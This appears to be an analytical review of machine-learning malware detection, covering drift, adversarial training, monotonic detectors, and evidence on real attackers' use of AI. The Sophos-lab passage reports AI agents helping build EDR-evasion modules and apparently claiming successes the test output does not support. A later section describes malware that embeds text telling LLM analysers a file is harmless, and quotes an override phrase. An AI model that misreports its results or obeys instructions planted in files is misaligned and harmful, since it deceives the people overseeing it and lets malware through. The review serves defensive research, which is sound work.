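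Saul and colleagues conclude that Trident resists drift as well as monthly retraining does, while using far fewer resources. But it saves few labels. Their monthly retraining added a random 1% of the previous month's files, or about 66 labels a month, which is less than a day's work for the average company in the estimate that Kan and colleagues cite. Trident instead needs a sandbox report for every file, and a sandbox run can take five minutes or more. It is weakest on programs that crash in the sandbox or detect that they are in one, because their reports contain little for the rules to match.

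The test has a more serious weakness, because the language model's training data run to January 2025 and may include descriptions of the test malware, which dates from 2019 and 2020. To check, Saul and colleagues had a closely related model write new rules from 4,307 malicious files first seen in 2026, and tried these on 589 others from the same year. Recall was 93.9%, close to the 94.2% of the rules alone in the main test. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the rules' recall, but the check doesn't measure drift, since all the malware came from the same year. It also included no new harmless files, so the false positive rate on current software is unknown.

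### Attack, relabel, retrain

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which works as a loop. The defenders attack their own detector, add the altered files that got through to the training data with the correct label of malware, and retrain. Then they attack the new detector, and so on. In mathematical terms, they look for the model settings θ that solve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over *x*′ in V(*x*) of loss(f(*x*′), *y*) ]

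V(*x*) is the set of altered versions of the file *x* that the defenders consider, *y* is the correct label, and the loss is high when the detector f is wrong. The inner maximum represents the attack, which searches for the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimum represents retraining. In practice nobody can search all of V(*x*), so the detector learns to resist only the versions that the chosen attack finds.

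The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used by the detector DRMD. The attacker sees only a detector's verdicts and chooses from a fixed set of changes that preserve an Android app's behaviour. Within 20 queries, it got 78.8% of previously detected malware past its targets, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack.

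They then hardened seven Android detectors, including Drebin's linear model, DeepDrebin, HCC and DRMD, through 15 rounds of the loop. One set learned from the new attacker and another from an older attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had used on Drebin. Both attacks had full knowledge of the detectors. The average success rates afterwards were:

| Attack used for hardening | Success of the new attack | Success of the older attack |
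|---|---|---|
| New, learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with the new attacker also protected the detectors against the older one, but the reverse gave little protection. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the older attack follows the same procedure each time and produces similar files, while the new attacker tries many approaches as it learns. These results are averages, and protection varied by detector. After hardening with the new attacker, the older attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, but only 3.7% of the time against the random forest.

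The tradeoff was worse ordinary detection. In the first test month, the average F1 of the seven detectors fell from 80.4 to 74.8 on a 100-point scale. A linear model already designed to be hard to evade dropped the most, from 78.7 to 60.8.

Both attacks in this test used the same set of changes. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of that set. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. So hardening carried over well to a new strategy that used familiar changes, but poorly to unfamiliar changes.

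Gimenez and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks on a Windows model without reducing its ordinary detection performance. However, the training examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so the result may not extend to other attacks.

### Detectors with a guarantee

A provable guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the defenders tried. Gimenez and colleagues prove one that holds if permitted changes never lower a feature's value and the detector is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the detector's score.

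The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. It doesn't cover malware that the detector already misses, changes that the developers didn't list, or false alarms. It applies only to altered versions of a given program, so the detector can miss a new family without violating the guarantee.

Gimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic models on the 40 features that they had chosen as hard to reduce, and on the EMBER features. For robustness, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious files and counted the files that survived them all:

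| Model and features | ROC AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 40 chosen features | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 chosen features | 0.762 | 100% |
| Neural network, 40 chosen features | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network, 40 chosen features | 0.690 | 100% |
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.927 | 73.5% |

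With the 40 features, the guarantee lowered ROC AUC by 0.16 for the trees and 0.21 for the neural network. A monotonic model can't treat anything as a sign that a program is harmless. In a linear model like Drebin's, this would mean banning negative weights, such as the one for the address of a popular website. With a ROC AUC of 0.762, the model would rank a random harmless program above a random malicious one almost a quarter of the time, which is far too often for a product that must keep false alarms below 0.1%.

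An ordinary neural network with the same features also resisted every attack in the test. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the choice of features, and the guarantee mainly adds protection against permitted changes that nobody tried. That protection has some value, because even with zero successes on 200 files, the true success rate of those same attacks could be as high as about 1.5%. In the EMBER rows, the monotonic model was no harder to evade than the ordinary one. Some EMBER features can fall when an attacker adds material to a file, so the first condition fails.

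Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. So if an accurate and robust detector exists, a monotonic version of it does too. But the proof doesn't show how to find the transformation or that such a detector exists.

ERDALT tries to learn the transformation from 1,033 examples of altered files. Its first layer combines features into values that the known changes never lower, then passes them to a monotonic network. For example, if a change always lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, the layer can use their sum, which stays the same. On EMBER features, ERDALT reached a ROC AUC of 0.930 and resisted attacks on 96.0% of files, compared with 0.916 and 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its robustness would be guaranteed if the developers knew every effect that the permitted changes could have on the features.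 Because ERDALT has only examples to learn from, its robustness is measured rather than guaranteed, as with adversarial training.

None of these detectors was tested in date order. The 550 malware families in the test set were absent from training, though, so the scores reflect new families to some extent. A monotonic model might also resist one kind of drift. Half of the unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list are signs of goodware that were spreading in malware, and a model that ignores signs of goodware would be unaffected by their spread. It would still get worse as signs of malware became less common in malware.

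### Does a remedy for one problem help with the other?

Drift makes evasion easier, at least for an attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts. McFadden and colleagues modified malware that detectors had caught, and 70.0% of the samples from the detectors' training year then evaded detection. The rate was 78.7% for malware from the following year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. This is probably because newer malware scores closer to the detection threshold, as it did in tests by Angioni and colleagues, so a smaller change is enough.

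Preventing drift might then be expected to help against attackers too. McFadden and colleagues tested this on Hypercube, with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained the seven detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and followed them through the later years, up to three years for the first group and two for the second. To measure performance they took the AUT for F1 and averaged it over the two training years, as Chow and colleagues recommend, and they did the same for attack success. They compared five ways of maintaining a detector, with ten repetitions of each:

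| Maintenance | F1 over time (out of 100) | Attack success, model known | Attack success, only verdicts seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning, 400 labels a month | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training before deployment | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

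Active learning nearly doubled F1 but left the detectors almost as easy to evade as before. Training on recent malware teaches a detector what malware now looks like but does little to prepare it for files altered to evade detection. Adversarial training made the detectors harder to evade but improved F1 over time only slightly, by 2.8 points on average, with gains for four of the seven detectors. Those gains may have come from the variety that the altered files added to the training data.

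The attack success rates leave out malware that a detector misses without any attack, so they don't show how much it catches overall. Suppose 1,000 malicious apps arrive, and a detector would catch 500 of them with active learning but only 250 with adversarial training (invented figures). If an attacker who knows the model alters all 1,000, the detector catches about 9 with active learning and about 250 with adversarial training. If nobody alters them, it catches twice as many with active learning. Which method is better depends on how much of the incoming malware has been altered to evade that particular detector.

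Hardening the detector and then updating it monthly kept most of the gain in F1, but attack success rose from almost zero to about 20%. The monthly updates contain no altered files, so each one probably shifts the decision boundary without preserving what the detector learned during hardening. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, although McFadden and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

Robust active learning runs one round of the attack on each month's new malware and adds the results to that month's update. It brought attack success back below 1%. F1 was 0.8 points lower than with active learning alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drift and evasion therefore seem to need separate remedies, but the two can work together if every update repeats the hardening.

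### Hardening a detector that adapts to drift

Li and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with the image-based Windows detector they had attacked. Each monthly update combines a fixed set of older labelled files with the 500 newer ones. Training pushes the detector towards features that look alike in both groups, until a second network trained to tell old files from new ones has difficulty doing so.

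Hardening such a detector on the new files alone reduced the success rate of the white-box attack on feature values from 100% to 28.6%, and hardening it on both the new and old files reduced the rate to 3.2%. Recall on unaltered malware fell slightly, from 70.3% without a defence to 66.6% with hardening on both groups.

This protection weakened sharply against larger changes. When Li and colleagues let the attacker make changes four times as large, the attack success rate against the stronger defence rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training with the larger changes reduced that rate to 12.1%, but recall on unaltered malware fell to 57.5%.

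Against the black-box attack on real programs, hardening on only the new files was the best choice instead. It lowered attack success from 12.9% to 5.1%, with recall at 70.0%. Hardening on the old files as well lowered attack success slightly further, to 3.2%, but recall fell to 31.3% and the time to prepare each monthly update rose from about 45 minutes to more than 18 hours.

Hardening a detector against one attack did not protect it against the other. Detectors hardened against altered programs still failed every time under the white-box attack, and those hardened against the white-box attack let through between 10.2% and 15.0% of altered programs, about the same as the undefended detector. The two attacks make different kinds of change, so this fits the finding on Android that hardening depends on the changes used in training. A low success rate for an attack on feature values is therefore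 poor evidence that a detector is safe against altered files.

Li and colleagues suggest running several detectors side by side, each hardened against a different kind of attack, and flagging a file if any one of them flags it. They have not built this system, and it would raise more false alarms. Two detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each could together flag up to 2% of goodware.

### When attackers keep adapting too

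In their comparison of five maintenance methods, McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month but trained each attacker only once, during the detector's training period. This probably explains why adversarial training appears to hold attack success to 0.1% here but only to 9.9% in their earlier test, where the attacker trained against the hardened detector itself. Robust active learning held attack success to 0.6% in the comparison, but the rate could be much higher against an attacker that retrains after each detector update.

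They also kept the attacker's set of changes fixed in that comparison. The jump from 8.7% to 91.3% came from a separate experiment in which the detector got no updates in response. Whether monthly hardening could keep up with attackers who find new changes would depend on how soon the defenders discover those changes and add them to the attack they use in training.

Attackers could also interfere with the hardening. Robust active learning starts from each month's newly labelled malware, and the experiment assumed that correct labels arrived at once. Malware that passed as goodware during labelling would not enter the hardening step, and it would train the detector to treat similar files as harmless. A test that combined these pressures would let both sides retrain every month, with delayed and imperfect labels, and would report recall on altered and unaltered malware at a fixed false positive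 rate.

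## What do real malware authors do?

The attackers in these experiments were researchers, or software following researchers' rules. Evidence about people who write malware for profit or a government comes mostly from files uploaded to public scanners, computers that criminals failed to secure, and security products on customers' machines. Most companies that publish this evidence also sell malware protection.

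### Testing drafts before release

Saul and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no engine flags it. This is a simple black-box attack, because the developer sees the verdicts but doesn't need to know whether a signature, a hand-written rule or a learned model produced them.

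When a malware developer tests a draft against a set of antivirus engines and every engine misses it, it is hard to say what the developer has evaded. The draft got past both the signatures and the learned models, but the change that let it through may have affected only the signatures. A research classifier might still catch the file easily. Testing is also a plausible cause of drift, because the files that reach victims are the ones that passed, and a model trained on older malware may have seen few like them.

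Nobody knows how common it is for malware developers to test their samples on VirusTotal. Victims and researchers also upload malware there, so an upload doesn't prove that a developer was testing, and developers who test privately don't show up in its data.

### Do attackers use the methods that researchers study?

In 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues published "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient tells an attacker how much a model's score would change with a small change in each feature, and calculating it requires the complete model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues drew on both industry and academia and could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to craft a real attack. Anderson co-created EMBER, and Pierazzi, another co-author, led the attack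 on Drebin, so the criticism comes partly from people who do this kind of research.

This is weak evidence that no such attacker exists, because an altered file doesn't show how its author found the change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives practical reasons to expect few of them. Real attackers can't see a deployed model's internal values, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to query the detector, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model or its outputs.

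That paper is about network intrusion detection systems. Its first reason also applies to most antivirus products, but its second does not, because anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal or install a commercial product. Malware authors can therefore test their work more easily than network intruders can, even without access to a model's internals.

In defense of gradient attacks, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes, measure the effect and keep the best ones. Gradients would then be a faster way to find files that the attacker could find anyway. This argument is reasonable when the attacker can see the classifier's score. With only a verdict, random search is much slower, because most failed attempts give no sign of progress.

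Attackers can also avoid the classifier altogether. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questioned whether the usual research test, which counts how many altered inputs a model still classifies correctly, fits deployed systems. It pointed out that attackers have other methods. Someone with a stolen password, for example, may not need to get a malicious file past a classifier to enter a network.

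### Malware that every engine missed

In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues include a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five flagged when the files were scanned again 30 or more days later. The general LightGBM classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.57 on these files, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set.

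Part of this drop occurs because the share of malware falls from half to 2% when the challenge files replace the ordinary malware. But that change alone can lower the score only so far.

On the ordinary test set, an average of 0.3% of flagged files are harmless across all levels of recall. The challenge test has 48 times as much goodware per malicious file, which can raise that average at most 48-fold, to about 14%. If the challenge files had been ordinary malware, the area under the precision-recall curve would therefore have been at least 0.86. The remaining drop, from 0.86 to 0.57, must come from the challenge files themselves.

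The same calculation works for the models that Joyce and colleagues trained on one file format at a time:

| Format | Malware share, challenge test | Area, ordinary test | Lowest area that rarity alone could cause | Area, challenge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 1.8% | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 1.3% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Windows, .NET | 2.6% | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
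| Android | 1.1% | 0.988 | No useful limit | 0.24 |
| Linux | 11.4% | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| PDF | 11.8% | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Joyce and colleagues say Android and 64-bit Windows files are particularly difficult. The table supports this for 64-bit Windows. For Android, the rarity of malicious files could in principle explain the whole drop, because the test has only 256 of them among 24,000 harmless files and the model was already weaker.

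The challenge files are also hard because Joyce and colleagues chose ones that the antivirus engines had all missed at first. The LightGBM model probably shares some of the engines' blind spots, because it learned from labels they supplied and, like many of them, examines files without running them. Its score of 0.57 therefore doesn't show how it would do on evasive malware in general.

The number 6,315 also doesn't show how often malware gets past every engine, because Joyce and colleagues do not say how many malicious files they searched to find those 6,315. The set leaves out the most successful evasions, because a file needed at least five detections at the later scan to qualify. The score doesn't measure time decay either, since the files come from all 64 weeks of collection, including the training year.

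Joyce and colleagues describe the files as evasive, but a lack of detections doesn't show that anyone designed them to evade detection. A file may go undetected because it is rare, is the first of a new family, or does little harm by itself, like the Gappusin apps that Drebin often missed. A few files may be harmless programs that several engines later flagged by mistake. Proving intent would require something like a series of drafts or the malware author's notes, which investigators see only when the author is careless.

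### A criminal test laboratory

In May 2026, an unfamiliar device appeared in the account of a customer of Sophos, a security company, and set off alerts about files in a test folder. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published that June, explained that the device held a laboratory for testing malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These endpoint detection and response (EDR) products monitor running programs as well as checking files.

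The attacker used a commercial coding assistant and about a dozen AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. One agent set the rules for the others, another tested the malware, and the rest did supporting work such as writing documentation. The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 evasion techniques. People still reviewed the results and guided the next round. Sophos found that AI mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments, and linked the operation to ransomware and data theft.

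The agents reported that most of the early modules failed, but that almost all of them got past the EDR products after several revisions. The recorded test output doesn't clearly support this, and in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), Sophos says it lacks the data to fully explain the discrepancy. The agents may have reported successes that didn't happen. Sophos's own product detected at least some of the files, and those alerts led its analysts to the lab.

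The evidence that AI saved time is better, though not precise. Sophos estimates in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that the agents turned weeks of manual work into days. It judged how long a person would have taken, without comparing the agents with people doing the same work.

Sophos has a commercial reason to publicise the case. Sophos (2026) promotes it as one of the first provable demonstrations of attackers using AI to drive their operations, and the June account ends by advising readers to deploy EDR and listing Sophos protections. But the company also published the doubts about the attacker's success rate, even though they make the story less dramatic.

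Sophos collects data from more than 625,000 customer organisations, yet says AI assistance is invisible in many incidents. It could prove AI assistance in this case only because its analysts could examine a device that held the development files. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show. On the criminal forums it monitors, some users want to hire people to write prompts for AI models, while others dismiss AI or worry that it will take work away from malware developers.

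### How much AI-linked malware reaches victims?

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the threat research group Unit 42, McBroom collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them in the records of Unit 42's parent company, the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers outside test environments. The others were mostly proofs of concept, files that organisations had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

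The selection was deliberately broad and included cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Even among the 12, AI sometimes plays only a small role. One is a fake recipe app, and another was included because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. Seven are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware family that several groups of researchers believe was partly written with a language model. All seven date from the first six days of January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. Unit 42 says their evasion includes trying to switch off the computer's antivirus protection, which is different from altering a file to lower a classifier's score.

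Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, and that existing products detect it. Several limits apply to this conclusion:

- The endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end more than a year before publication and before the Sophos laboratory came to light.
- They cover only Palo Alto Networks' customers, and a file that never reached them may have infected someone else.
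- The search looked for exact copies of known files. A new version of the same malware would not match, so the count may miss malware that changes often.
- All 405 samples came from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service, VirusTotal or published research. Malware that nobody had recognised could not be among them.

Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but this result is less impressive because somebody had already identified those samples. The challenge set has the opposite bias, since it contains only malware that engines missed at first. Neither collection can give the detection rate for AI-written malware as a whole. Unit 42's article also recommends its own company's products, and the finding that they already stop AI-linked malware supports that recommendation.

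The threat intelligence group at Google Cloud, which sells security services, said in 2026 that AI-assisted coding had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, which changes its form from copy to copy, and had helped attackers evade defences. The group also found AI-generated decoy code in malware it linked to suspected Russian groups. The decoys are evidence that attackers tried to evade detection, but they don't show how many detectors they fooled.

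Some malware also uses a language model while it runs. PromptSteal, which Google's researchers found a Russian state group using against Ukraine, uses a model to generate commands (Assured, 2025). According to Sophos, such malware is harder to analyse without running it because the commands are not in the file, but its connection to an AI service can reveal it. Reports of AI malware need careful checking, since PromptLock, which researchers first presented as AI-powered ransomware in August 2025, was most likely an academic proof of concept.

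### VoidLink

The clearest case of fast AI-assisted development is VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling compromised Linux machines. *VoidLink* (January 2026), by the security company Check Point's research group, relies on planning documents and source code that the developer accidentally left exposed online. The documents date the start of the project to late November 2025. A test record from 4 December shows working software with more than 88,000 lines of code, although the AI-written plan had allowed at least 20 weeks. Check Point believes that one person directed the work and that AI wrote nearly all of the code. Its researchers gave the same planning documents to a coding assistant, which produced similar code.

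The developer may have started the week with an existing version of VoidLink. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported in February that it knew of VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025. Talos thinks these attacks used version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. Check Point had also found signs that the developer gave the AI a small existing codebase, which the AI then completely rewrote. If Talos is right, the AI rebuilt and extended an existing design in a week, which is still fast but less remarkable than creating one.

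Check Point came to study VoidLink after somebody submitted a version of it to VirusTotal around 4 December. That would fit the pattern of malware authors testing drafts, but Check Point doesn't identify the submitter, who could also have been a victim or another researcher.

VoidLink can recognise some security products and adapt its behaviour to them. Neither company measured how often this works, or whether a learned file classifier would flag the program. Talos says the attackers it saw using VoidLink got in with stolen login details or through software flaws, and did not seem to use AI in the intrusions themselves. Talos also can't rule out that some of the activity was an authorised security exercise, because VoidLink records its users' actions as legal oversight would require.

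Check Point asks how many other advanced toolkits AI has helped to build without leaving such evidence. Nobody can answer that from leaked files, because they come only from careless developers. A Cisco Talos study from August 2026 has the same limitation, since it relied on logs of AI requests that attackers had left on computers. The study found that novices used AI to assemble buggy malware, while skilled attackers gained more from it.

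### Malware written to mislead AI analysts

Many security tools now extract text from suspicious files and ask a language model to assess it. In response, some malware authors deliberately target the model by adding text addressed to it, such as a false statement that the program is harmless.

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced this technique through four malware families for Cisco Talos, using 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. In the first family, the text is a comment that has no effect when the program runs, so its only plausible purpose is to influence an AI reader. Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate sources. These findings are direct evidence of intent, unlike the lack of detections in EMBER2024.

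Talos's findings are much weaker evidence that these techniques succeed. The best of them steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. That rate depends on the models and instructions Talos tested, so it is a poor guide to how often commercial products are fooled. Fetterman adds that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it. Talos found its samples partly by searching for such language, so its count would leave out any wording the search did not cover. Cisco also sells security products. Fetterman advises keeping AI in the analysis process but treating any text in a file as evidence, never as an instruction.

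Misleading text of this kind would probably have little effect on a classifier like Drebin or the EMBER model, which takes a list of numbers as input and doesn't follow instructions. It matters more for newer designs such as Trident, although Trident limits the damage by using its language model only when its other two components disagree.

### Does faster writing mean better evasion?

Sophos's laboratory and the VoidLink documents both suggest that AI can speed up writing and revising malware. None of the companies tested whether AI-written malware gets past a learned detector more often than malware written by people. The high success rates in laboratory studies don't show whether it does, because researchers obtained them with attacks designed for a particular model, often with full knowledge of it.

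Unit 42's argument that AI changes only how malware is written is most convincing for products that monitor running programs. It is weaker for static classifiers, which classify a file by its structure and contents, because these depend partly on how the file was written and built. Malware that behaves in familiar ways could still look new to the EMBER model if AI had rewritten it from scratch. Rewriting might also make programs more alike, if many authors use the same few AI models.

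Producing new versions faster could also help attackers, even if no single file is harder to detect. Even with monthly retraining, a 30-day label delay leaves a detector's newest training data 45 days old on average. If an author needs days instead of weeks to produce a new version, more versions can appear before the detector is trained on the first, and each one may evade detection.

One way to test this would be to compare a detector's recall on AI-written and human-written malware from the same months, but it is hard to label files as one or the other. A dataset can record when a file appeared and how many engines flagged it. As Sophos found, though, investigators usually learn whether AI helped write a file only when they get hold of the author's own files.
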